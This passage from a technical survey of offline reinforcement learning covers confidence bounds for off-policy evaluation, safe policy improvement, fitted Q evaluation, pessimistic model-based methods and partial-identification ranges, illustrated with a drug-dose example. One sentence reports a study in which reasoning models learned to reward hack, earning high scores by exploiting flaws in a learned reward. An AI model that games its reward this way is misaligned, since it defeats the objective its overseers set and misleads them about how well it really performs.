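An estimate that is right on average may still be badly wrong for the one log at hand. Before a policy runs, it is more useful to have a value that the policy will reach or exceed with, say, 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a lower bound for independent quantities between 0 and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no lower than the observed mean minus

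b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

In the ten-step example, returns lie between 0 and 1, but weighted returns lie between 0 and 1,024. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1,024 × √(2.996/20,000) ≈ 12.5. An estimated survival rate of 50% would have a lower bound of about −12, which is useless. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 157 million episodes.

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it depends on the largest possible value but not on how rarely that value occurs. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance, and its term for the largest value shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. If half the matching patients survive, its margin is about 1.5 at 10,000 episodes. At a million episodes, its margin is about 0.07, compared with 1.25 for Hoeffding's. In a case this simple, the evaluator can get a tighter bound by treating the ten matching episodes as ten runs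 of the target policy. If five of the ten patients survived, an exact binomial calculation gives a lower bound of 22% on the policy's survival rate.

Because importance weights vary widely in practice, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) caps each weighted return at a threshold before applying a Bernstein-type inequality. Capping cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. The paper uses a twentieth of the log to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound, because tuning the threshold on the same records would invalidate the guarantee.

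One test used 100,000 episodes of a simplified mountain-car task, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill within 20 steps. A weighted return could in theory exceed a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

| Inequality | What the margin depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible weighted return | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | largest possible weighted return and sample variance | −129,703 |
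| Anderson | all observed weighted returns | 0.055 |
| Capped Bernstein | chosen threshold and sample variance | 0.154 |

All four bounds are valid and use the same records, but only the last two are useful in practice. The cap helps because the largest possible weights are much larger than the weights that actually occur. It would not help in the ten-step example, where every matching survivor has the same weight.

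The team also evaluated an advertising policy in a simulator built from a large company's website data. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one earned 0.086. With two million episodes from the existing policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With five million, the bound was 0.0803. Logs of this size were realistic for the website, which had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but few hospitals could collect as many episodes.

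Thomas and colleagues prove that their bound holds even when the log lacks support. They scale returns to run from 0 to 1, so an unsupported action contributes 0, the worst possible return, and the estimate is never too high on average. In the dose example, with survival scored as 1, the plain estimate of 40% has a Hoeffding margin of about five points. We can therefore be 95% confident that the proposed policy would save at least 35% of patients, even if the high dose kills everyone who takes it. This bound is unhelpful because 70% survive without any drug. The guarantee also fails if we score death as −1 and survival as 0.

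*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) bounds the error in the whole distribution of outcomes for one-step problems. Its bound has a similar split between a part that reflects chance and depends on the data, and an unavoidable bias from missing overlap between the policies. *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to compute confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic records. Synthetic records may help when the log is small, but they can't be checked against real outcomes for an unsupported action.

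Approximate bounds assume that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution, or estimate its distribution by bootstrapping (resampling the log many times). *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a version based on a fitted model for problems with few enough states to list in a table. Approximate bounds need far fewer episodes but can fail more often than their stated error rate. Ordinary resampling is particularly risky when one rare episode should carry most of the weight, because it cannot draw an episode that is missing from the log.

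*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a narrow interval centred above the behaviour policy's value is a sign that deployment is safe. That is reasonable if the whole interval lies above that value and the log covers the target policy. In the dose example, the self-normalised estimate of 80% would also have a narrow interval, but the estimate would come entirely from patients who took the low dose.

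### Choosing a better policy safely

A learner that searches for a new policy tends to find one whose estimate is too high by luck. If 20 candidates are all slightly worse than the current policy and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh avoid this by searching with a fifth of the log and keeping the rest for a single test. The search picks the candidate with the highest predicted performance among those it predicts will pass. The algorithm returns that policy if its lower bound on the remaining records is at least the required value. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the existing policy stays in place.

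On the mountain-car task, the version with the exact bound found a safe improvement from 900 episodes, or 400 when the search used cross-validation to limit overfitting. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50 in some experiments. At an allowed error rate of 5%, bad policies passed in fewer than 0.6% of mountain-car trials and in none of the trials on the other two tasks. The guarantee applies to each test separately, so the risk accumulates with each repetition.

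"Safe" here refers only to the average return, so a policy could pass the test by helping many patients a little while killing a few. Seldonian algorithms, introduced in 2019, extend the design to cover such harms. The user defines each unwanted behaviour as a measurable quantity with a limit, and sets an acceptable probability of violating that limit. The algorithm returns a solution only if it passes the test for every behaviour. In reinforcement learning, these tests typically still rely on importance weights, and they can detect only harms that the user has defined and that appear in the log.

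Better estimators allow more improvement from the same log. Jiang and Li chose among mountain-car policies by subtracting a safety margin, a multiple of the standard error, from each estimate. The doubly robust version gained much more than plain weighting. With plain weighting, they could rarely accept a policy very different from the existing one. Both versions gained most with no margin, because most of the candidates were good. Testing mostly good candidates does not show whether a method can reject bad ones, so Jiang and Li repeated the experiment with candidates trained to do as badly as possible. Smaller margins let more harmful policies through, and the doubly robust version was about as safe as plain weighting at 5,000 episodes.

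Another approach changes the policy only where there is enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB, 2017) starts from a baseline, usually the behaviour policy, and counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It moves the remaining probability to the well-covered action with the highest estimated value. In the paper's example, the baseline takes one rarely logged action with probability 0.1 and two well-covered actions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. The new policy leaves the first at 0.1, gives 0.7 to the better of the other two, and leaves the remaining 0.2 where it was. A variant never raises the probability of a rarely logged action but may lower it if the action looks bad. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) notes that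 the safety proof covers the first version, while the variant performs better in experiments.

For the original dose trial, SPIBB would give everyone the low dose, because the log has no records of the high dose and the baseline policy never gives it. If the trial had instead given the high dose to 1% of patients, and the log held only ten of them, SPIBB with a threshold of 50 records would keep giving it to 1%, whether those ten had lived or died. The variant could stop giving it if they had died.

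The method requires the baseline's probabilities, which hospital records do not contain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for a baseline estimated from the log, in problems with finitely many states. Whether the baseline is known or estimated, the fallback is only as safe as the baseline. If doctors have rarely but repeatedly given a harmful drug, the first version of SPIBB will keep giving it at the same rate until the log contains enough cases to justify a change.

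## Predicting the outcome with a learned value function or model

Reweighting cannot supply an outcome for the high dose, so the evaluator has to fit a function to the records and use it to predict that outcome.

In the dose example, let the three doses be 0, 1 and 2 units. A straight line through the two observed survival rates predicts 0.90 for the high dose and 0.85 for the proposed policy. The curve 0.80 − 0.10 × (dose − 1)² also passes through both rates, but it peaks at the low dose and predicts 0.70 for the high dose and 0.75 for the policy. A more sharply bending curve that also fits both rates predicts 0.20 for the high dose. Testing the fits on held-out patients would not distinguish between them, because all three make the same predictions for everyone in the log. A pharmacologist who knows when the drug becomes toxic might be able to rule some of them out.

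When treatment has several steps, the evaluator can either fit the value function directly or fit a dynamics model and simulate the policy with it. When treatment has one step, both methods amount to predicting survival from dose.

### Fitted Q evaluation

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proposed a method that finds Q through a series of ordinary regressions. The method uses the fact that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next.

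1. Start with any guess Q₀(s,a), such as zero everywhere.
2. For each logged state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, compute the target y = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q₀(s′,a′), summing over the actions a′ that the target policy might take in s′.
3. Fit a regression that predicts y from s and a. The result is Q₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the newest Q, for K rounds in all.
5. Average the final Q over the starting states and the target policy's actions there.

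If the first guess is zero, the first round estimates the immediate rewards, the second adds the rewards one step later, and so on. The method doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities or long products of weights. It also gives a number for any action, since step 2 uses the estimated value of a′ whether or not the log contains that action in s′.

Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most

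√γ / (1 − γ)^(3/2) × [ √β (2d + ε) + a term that vanishes as K grows ].

Here ε is the sampling error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n records, and d is the worst error the chosen family of functions makes in representing the result of one update. The coefficient β measures how much more common a state-action pair can become under other policies than in the log. If the behaviour policy takes every action with probability above 1/M, and no state becomes more than L times as common as in the log, β is at most LM. The high dose has probability zero in the log, so β is infinite and the bound is useless.

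Fitted Q evaluation did well in the paper's own tests. In a navigation game on an 8×8 grid with holes, it estimated the cost of falling into holes about as well as doubly robust estimators did. The log for that game held 5,000 episodes from a policy that followed the shortest path but made random mistakes. In a car-racing game whose states were 96×96-pixel images, fitted Q evaluation was clearly more accurate than both doubly robust estimation and per-decision weighting. Both logs came from policies that sometimes acted at random, so they included some falls and some bad driving for the regressions to train on.

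*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports much worse results. It used fitted Q evaluation to score 20 learned policies on each of 32 tasks and compared the scores with the policies' actual returns. The correlation averaged 0.01, so the scores were nearly useless for ranking the policies. Adding a penalty on overestimates raised the average to 0.37.

### Rollouts in a learned model

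The other approach fits a dynamics model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The evaluator draws a starting state from the log, lets the target policy choose an action, samples the next state and reward from the model, and repeats from the new state until the episode ends. The estimate is the average return over many rollouts.

A fitted model can be used to evaluate any number of policies, and the evaluator can change the reward without refitting the rest of the model. People can also inspect the rollouts for implausible predictions, such as a heart rate of 900, which are easier to spot than a wrong Q-value. Rollouts take little compute, so the evaluator can run enough of them that chance variation is seldom a problem. However, more rollouts don't reduce the model's errors. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so a small early error can lead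 to states unlike any in the log.

### How one missing action spoils other estimates

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a learner assigns to states and actions missing from its data. The error spreads to the estimates for actions that are in the data. Suppose the log has 1,000 records of drug A in state 1, all leading to state 2. In state 2 the target policy gives drug B, which nobody in the log received there. B's true value is 0.2, but the fitted function predicts 0.9. If the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, step 2 above sets the target for all 1,000 records of A to 0.9. The estimate for A is then 0.7 too high, even though A has excellent coverage, and the error also affects the estimates for every state that leads to state 1.

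In reinforcement learning, building targets from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping, a term unrelated to the resampling method of the same name. Because of bootstrapping, the evaluator has to check coverage for the first action and at every state the target policy may reach.

Missing records are the most obvious cause of extrapolation error, but Fujimoto and colleagues describe two others. If outcomes are random, a few records may give the wrong frequencies for the next state. The regression also gives the most weight to the most common records, so it may fit badly for situations the target policy often encounters. Reweighting the regression can help with this last problem, but only where records exist.

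Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that trains a policy to choose the actions its value network scores highest. In each test, a new learner trained only on another learner's log. In the first, the log held a million steps with a lot of random noise added to the actions, which should have given broad coverage. The new learner still did much worse than the one that had produced the log, and its value estimates were unstable. In the second test, two learners trained side by side on identical records, but only one of them chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In the third, the log came from a trained expert. The new learner soon preferred actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

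The second test is the most informative because both learners used the same algorithm and data. A learner that can choose its actions will try one it overrates, get a worse result than it predicted and lower its estimate, but the learner without control never got that correction.

The team proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model suggests actions similar to those in the log for the current state, and the learner picks the highest-valued suggestion after a small adjustment. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. For problems with finitely many states and no randomness in the outcomes, the paper also proves that a value computed from the log is exact for every reward function if and only if the policy stays within logged states and actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness on Atari games, where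 existing algorithms did worse than the behaviour policy. A version of BCQ for discrete actions did best. Neither version would help to value the high dose, since both avoid actions unlike those in the log.

### Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the estimate for each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. With 100 actions, the highest averages 2.51. Similarly, if ten new drugs each saved 70% of patients and the model's errors had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the drug with the highest estimate would appear to save about 78% on average.

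Bootstrapping makes this overestimation worse when the learner takes the highest estimate at every step. Suppose all ten actions earn nothing and lead to the same next state, which offers ten more such actions, and so on indefinitely, with fresh errors in each round of fitting. At γ = 0.9, the average estimate climbs towards 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or about 13.9, although the true value is zero.

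Predicted values tend to be least accurate for actions with few or no records, so the learner ranks these actions highest more often than it should. SCOPE-RL's *Overview*, part of the documentation for an offline-learning software library, describes how the resulting overestimates spread until the learned policy chooses harmful actions.

Fitted Q evaluation of a fixed policy does not take a maximum, so it can overestimate or underestimate the policy's value. But if the policy came from a learner that maximised values fitted to the same log, the evaluation can repeat the errors that made the policy look good. Dynamics models have the same weakness. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy trained in the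 model can learn to visit repeatedly.

### From model error to value error

The simulation lemma limits how far a model's errors can distort a policy's value. Assume that the rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and R, and that the model's distribution over next states is within e of the true one in total variation, meaning that at most a fraction e of the probability is misplaced.

The derivation compares the true value V with the model's value V̂. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Dann and colleagues subtract one equation from the other, which cancels the rewards and leaves two terms:

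V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × (expected gap at the true next state) + γ × (error from misplacing the next state)

The second term compares the average of V̂ over the true next states with its average over the predicted ones. Since V̂ lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), misplacing a share e of the probability changes the average by at most eR/(1 − γ). The first term is the same gap one step later, so the argument repeats. Adding up all the steps multiplies the one-step error by γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ/(1 − γ). Therefore

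|V − V̂| ≤ γeR / (1 − γ)².

With e = 0.01, this bound is tolerable at γ = 0.9 but almost uninformative at γ = 0.99. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the smallest bound that holds under the same assumptions.

| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma, e = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10R | 0.9R | 0.83R |
| 0.99 | 100R | 99R | 49.7R |

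The original bound is loose because it adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability that the model and reality still have in common, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. An example of their worst case is a machine that earns R at every step and never fails in the model, but in reality has a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. At γ = 0.99, the machine's value is 100R in the model and 50.3R in reality, even though the model's next-state predictions are 99% right. The true value of the policy that does best in the model can be lower than that of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound.

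All of this requires e to hold for the states and actions that the target policy visits, so a low average error on the log is not enough. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma with separate terms for the model's error and for the difference between the target policy and the policy that collected the data. Dann and colleagues multiply the error on the log by a coverage constant, which is the largest ratio of how often the target policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the log. The guarantee fails if the target policy visits a pair that never appears in the log.

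Their own solution is to train the model against a policy that searches for the model's errors, and to collect real data wherever the policy finds them. This reduced prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 on continuous control tasks. However, the error-seeking policy has to run in the real environment, so the method is unsuitable when the errors that most need correcting involve dangerous actions.

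### When the right family of functions is not enough

For a single step, knowing the right form of the value function can make up for missing data on some actions. If survival rises in a straight line with dose, two doses determine the line, and 0.90 is a good estimate for the third. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that this reasoning can fail for long episodes. They assume that the action values of every policy are exactly linear in d known features and that the log covers all d feature directions equally, which is the best coverage possible in this sense. Even so, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can require on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records for episodes of H steps.

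Their example has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step, and the log contains only the ordinary ones. The features of the special state are the sum of the first m features, divided by √m. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value is √m times the value of taking one of the two actions in an ordinary state. That action leads from each ordinary state to the special state of the next step, so the value grows by another factor of √m with every step back from the end. At the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of +1 or −1. The mean reward is 0 in one world and m^(−H/2) in the other, and this is the only difference between the worlds that can be detected from the log. The episode starts in the special state, which has value 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

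With 20 features and ten steps, the evaluator needs roughly ten billion records to distinguish an average reward of 0 from one of 0.00001. No method can avoid this requirement, because the two logs differ only in that average.

Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which a standard regression method avoids the problem. The first is that the log stays close to what the target policy would encounter. If the mismatch at each step is at most a factor C, their bound on the squared error contains Cᴴ, which over ten steps is about 2.6 for C = 1.1 and 1,024 for C = 2. The second is completeness, which also appears in proofs for fitted visit ratios. It corresponds to d = 0 in the bound by Le and colleagues, where d is an error, not the number of features. With completeness and adequate feature coverage, the number of records needed grows only polynomially with episode length. Le and colleagues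 acknowledge that one cannot, in general, estimate how far a family is from complete, so in practice completeness remains an assumption.

### Deliberately low estimates

Many methods respond to these problems with pessimism. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this while it fits the value function. According to SCOPE-RL, it adds the following penalty to the usual regression error:

α × [ average Q of the actions with the highest estimates − average Q of the logged actions ]

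Minimising the total lowers high values that have no support in the log and holds up the values of logged actions. A larger α makes the learner more cautious. SCOPE-RL adds that CQL can be too conservative to generalise well.

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, apply pessimism to a dynamics model instead. They train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting weights, and treat disagreement among the members as a sign of ignorance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form of MOPO's penalised reward as

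r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u is the uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL marks states and actions with high disagreement as a "halt" region. A rollout that enters this region receives a very large penalty, as *UNIQ* (2026) explains.

In the dose example, suppose the ensemble consists of the straight line and the curve that peaks at the low dose. They agree on the low dose but predict 0.90 and 0.70 for the high dose, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10. MOPO's estimate for the high dose is 0.70 with λ = 1 and 0.30 with λ = 5, and we can't tell from the log which to use. If MOReL halts on the high dose and scores this as death, its estimate for the proposed policy is 40%, the same as the plain weighted estimate.

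The simulation lemma guarantees that the penalised value is a lower bound if the penalty λu(s,a) is at least γe(s,a)R/(1 − γ) for every state and action, where e(s,a) is the model's error for that state and action. But e(s,a) is unknown for an untried action, and disagreement is only a substitute for it.

The substitute fails when all members make the same mistake. Suppose every member is a straight line fitted to a different resampling of the 1,000 patients. Their predictions for the high dose average 0.90 and have a standard deviation of about 0.044, compared with 0.02 for the low dose. With λ = 1, the penalised estimate is still about 0.86. These numbers would be the same if the high dose killed everyone, and a halt threshold of 0.05 would still allow that dose. The spread reflects how much the fitted line depends on which patients were in the trial, but not whether the relationship is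 linear, because every member is a straight line. Neural networks are more flexible, but the members of an ensemble usually share their data, inputs and architecture, so they may well extrapolate in the same way.

### How well pessimism works now

Ensembles remain a common choice in 2026. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent comparisons in which ensembles gave more accurate and better-calibrated uncertainty estimates than the alternatives. It also warns that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics outside the data and that the penalties need careful tuning. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) states that prediction error outside the data is typically highly correlated with uncertainty, but that poor uncertainty estimates often make the resulting policies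 perform and generalise worse.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) measured how well disagreement ranks a world model's errors, using 9,400 predictions on situations like those in its training data. One step ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A prediction from the quarter with the largest errors had higher disagreement than one from the rest about 80% of the time. By 11 to 15 steps ahead, the correlation had dropped to about 0.2. Across all steps together, the number of steps ahead ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. Disagreement is therefore a weak basis for a safety decision that depends on a long rollout, and an untried action is a harder case than anything in this test.

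The scale of disagreement also varies between tasks, so the same number can be alarming in one and trivial in another. *UNIQ* addresses this with conformal calibration, a family of methods that typically use errors on held-out records to set the scale. An untried action has no held-out records, so its scale has to come from actions that people did take.

Pessimism during offline training may not make later behaviour safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models trained first on fixed data and then online. More conservative offline training led to more online reward hacking, meaning that models earned high scores by exploiting flaws in a learned reward.

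Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether penalties are needed. Their method, NEUBAY, treats the ensemble as a sample of possible environments and looks for the policy with the best average return across them. It runs the model for H steps and uses the fitted value function to estimate the return after that, with weight γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512, so longer rollouts reduce the effect of overestimates in the value function. NEUBAY often plans 64 to 512 steps ahead and cuts a rollout short when disagreement within the ensemble exceeds a threshold, so it still depends on that disagreement to detect model errors.

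Across 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms and beat the best previous results on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that had moderate coverage. The paper illustrates why with a learner that has 100 choices between two slot machines and a log that contains only the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine, so a learner that strongly penalizes these differences never plays it, even if it pays every time. The Bayesian learner briefly tries the second machine and then settles on the better one, risking a small loss for a possible large gain.

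A short losing streak on a slot machine does little harm, but the equivalent in the dose example is giving patients the high dose to see whether they survive. The two approaches also give different estimates of the proposed policy's value before anyone tries it. If any survival rate from 0 to 1 is possible for the high dose, assuming the worst gives the policy a value of 0.40, while treating all those rates as equally likely gives it a value of 0.65.

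## Giving a range where the log is silent

A curve fitted to the data in the dose example gives one estimate for the high dose, but it depends on which curve the evaluator chose. Partial identification instead finds every value consistent with both the records and the evaluator's stated assumptions. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, recommends asking first what the data imply on their own, then what each further assumption adds.

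### Splitting the value into two parts

When episodes last one step, a policy's value is the sum of a supported and an unsupported part:

V = E[ Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) over supported actions ] + E[ Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) over unsupported actions ]

The evaluator can estimate the first part, V_S, by importance weighting or with a doubly robust estimator. The log contains nothing about the second. But if every reward lies between l and u, so does every Q(s,a), and the second part is at least l and at most u times the probability that the policy puts on unsupported actions. That probability is the support divergence D, so

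V_S + lD ≤ V ≤ V_S + uD.

The width of this range is (u − l)D. Nobody can narrow it without a further assumption, since the log would be the same whether the true value were at the top or the bottom of the range. Researchers call the two ends Manski bounds, after Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989). They also apply to a survey in which some people refuse to report their income, where the width is proportional to the share of missing answers.

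In the dose example, V_S is 0.40 and D is 0.5, so the proposed policy would save between 40% and 90% of patients. The plain weighted estimate gave one end of this range or the other, and the self-normalised estimate of 80% lies inside it. Each end has a standard error of about one percentage point, because the survival rate on the low dose comes from only 400 patients.

If rewards have no limit, as with the cost of a hospital stay, the range for the average is infinite. Manski shows that the median can still have useful bounds. Suppose a policy takes unsupported actions 20% of the time. The overall median then lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the outcomes on supported actions. It is at the lower end if all the missing outcomes are lower than every observed one, and at the upper end if they are all higher.

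### Limiting how fast outcomes can change

The policy that produced the log saves 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 80% = 74% of patients. A range from 40% to 90% doesn't show whether the proposed policy would do better, so the evaluator needs an assumption that links the high dose to the others.

Manski explains why assuming that survival changes continuously with dose is not enough. Continuity implies that survival is close to 80% at doses close enough to the low dose, but it doesn't determine whether one full dose step is close enough. The evaluator has to set a numerical limit on the change, such as a Lipschitz limit, which assumes that expected outcomes change by at most L per unit of distance. Liaw and Plaut made this assumption for a learner deciding when to abstain.

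| Largest change in survival per dose step (L) | Survival on the high dose | Value of the proposed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| no limit | 0 to 1 | 0.40 to 0.90 |

The lower end is 0.80 − L/2, so the claim that the new policy improves on the old one fails once L exceeds 0.12. L also can't be below 0.10, because observed survival rose by 0.10 between no drug and the low dose. The claim therefore holds only if L is between 0.10 and 0.12, meaning that survival changes at most slightly faster over the second dose step than over the first. Even that range may be too low, because the observed rise has a standard error of nearly 0.03 and the true change over the first step could be more than 0.12.

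A limit of this kind can never show that the proposed policy beats giving everyone the low dose, which saves 80%. It allows equal changes in survival in either direction, so the range always includes 80%. Assuming instead that a larger dose never lowers survival would give a range of 80% to 90%, but that assumption rules out the main danger of a drug that may be toxic.

### Smoothness across patients

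Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply the limit to states instead of doses. For a given action, they assume that people with similar recorded features have similar expected outcomes. (Their introduction states the support condition backwards, but their formulas have it the right way round.)

Suppose that 40% of patients who arrive 24 hours after a stroke and receive the clot-dissolving drug recover, that doctors never give the drug to patients who arrive later, and that the recovery rate with the drug changes by at most one percentage point per hour of delay. If doctors gave the drug to patients who arrive at 26 hours, between 38% and 42% would recover. At 30 hours, the range would be 34% to 46%.

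With many patients and several features, Khan and colleagues find each end of the range with a linear program. Each patient i has an unknown expected outcome tᵢ under the action. If the behaviour policy sometimes takes the action for patients like i, tᵢ must equal μ̂, the prediction of a model fitted to the log. Any two patients' values may differ by at most L times the distance between their features. One program finds the lowest average outcome for the target policy that these constraints allow, and a second finds the highest.

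The number of constraints grows with the square of the number of patients n, and solving the program with general methods can take on the order of n⁵ operations. Khan and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary, because the lowest possible value for an uncovered patient is simply

tᵢ = the largest value of μ̂(j) − L × distance(i, j) among covered patients j.

The shortcut works because one uncovered patient's bound can't tighten another's. In the stroke example, bounding recovery at 30 hours by going through 26 hours gives 38% − 4% = 34%, the same as going directly from 24 hours. With more features, a detour through another uncovered patient is usually longer than the direct route and never shorter, so it can't give a tighter bound. The evaluator can therefore bound each uncovered patient separately, in about n² operations. The shortcut still works if outcomes also have fixed limits, but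 it can fail if the evaluator combines smoothness with the assumption that outcomes only rise with some feature.

This method does not narrow the range for the high dose. It compares patients who received the same action, and no patient received the high dose, so the range goes back to 0.40 to 0.90. To narrow it, we had to assume something about the distance between doses.

Assuming smoothness also makes the ends of the range harder to estimate. With bounded outcomes alone, the mean squared error of each end shrinks as 1/n. With a Lipschitz limit and d features, it shrinks only as n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, and Khan and colleagues prove that no method can do better. Halving the typical error takes four times as many records in the first case, but eight times as many with a Lipschitz limit and one feature, and 128 times as many with five. The rate is slow because each end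 depends on the fitted model's value at particular points, often at the edge of the covered region. Standard confidence intervals do not apply at this rate, and Khan and colleagues leave constructing valid ones to future work.

### What the data can refute

Khan and colleagues tested their ranges on the yeast dataset, a classification benchmark with eight features scaled from 0 to 1. The policy chose one of four classes and received a reward of 1 if the class was correct. The behaviour policy matched the target policy, except that it never took actions that the target policy gave a probability below 0.05. For each sample size, the team drew 10,000 samples and counted how often the range contained the true value to within 0.01.

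| Limit L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| none | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The failures at L = 1 and L = 2 occurred because the data contradicted the assumption. As the sample grew, the fitted model changed faster than the limit allowed, so the program had no solution. At L = 2, this happened in only 0.5% of samples with 5,000 records but in about 89% of those with 10,000. A limit can therefore look sound in a fairly large log but prove wrong in one twice the size. The bottom row assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is true by construction. Even so, a quarter of its ranges missed the true value at 1,000 records, because they allow for missing actions but not for chance variation in the supported part.

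The second test used one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009. The site had shown articles at random, so the team could estimate the true click rate of any policy for comparison. They then kept only the 10,086 records that fitted a more selective behaviour policy. Under that policy, users with a low score on one feature saw only the more promising half of the articles. The target policies lowered the cut-off for a "low score", so some users would see articles that the behaviour policy never showed them.

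A fitted logistic regression overestimated the click rates. At L = 1, the smoothness ranges were 74% narrower than the Manski bounds for the target policy furthest from the behaviour policy, and 92% narrower for the closest. That is a large gain from a modest assumption, since L = 1 places no restriction on two users who differ by the maximum amount in one feature. Much of the gain probably comes from the weakness of the Manski bounds here, which allow for everyone clicking on the missing articles when only a few per cent of the site's visitors click.

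The evaluator can get a minimum for L from the log by finding the steepest change in the fitted model between any two covered patients, but no log can give a maximum, because outcomes may change faster outside the covered region. Manski describes a model's failure outside the observed region as "inherently not detectable". Khan and colleagues therefore advise against committing to one value of L. They suggest starting from the decision and working out how smooth the outcomes would have to be to justify it. For one of the Yahoo policies, a click rate of at least 4.5% was guaranteed if L was at most 0.5. In the dose example, the corresponding limit on L is 0.12, and a pharmacologist can judge better than a statistician whether that is plausible.

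### Several decisions in a row

In a longer episode, an untried action can also lead to unknown states, where later rewards are unknown too. We can handle this by following the policy only up to its first unsupported action, because everything before that point depends only on actions in the log. Let p be the probability that an episode contains an unsupported action. If the only reward is 1 for survival at the end, counting all such episodes as deaths gives a lower bound on the policy's value, and counting them all as survivals gives an upper bound that is higher by p.

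Even occasional unsupported actions can make the range wide. A policy that takes one at 5% of steps will do so at least once in 40% of ten-step episodes, so its range is 40 percentage points wide.

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) prove these bounds in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* and apply them to ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that turns intensive-care records into a simulated environment with 713 patient states and 25 treatments. The benchmark's designers estimated what follows a treatment in a given state only if the log contained that combination more than 20 times. They had to invent the results of the other 15,587 combinations (87% of the total), which include rarely logged treatments as well as untried ones.

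By default, a rare treatment in ICU-Sepsis works like the average of the well-logged treatments in the same state. The software also offers a rule under which a rare treatment leads straight to death. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.780 under the averaging rule, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782, and 0.008 under the death rule. Under averaging, choosing a rare treatment amounts to choosing a well-logged one at random, so the random policy only gets the results of treatments that clinicians used often.

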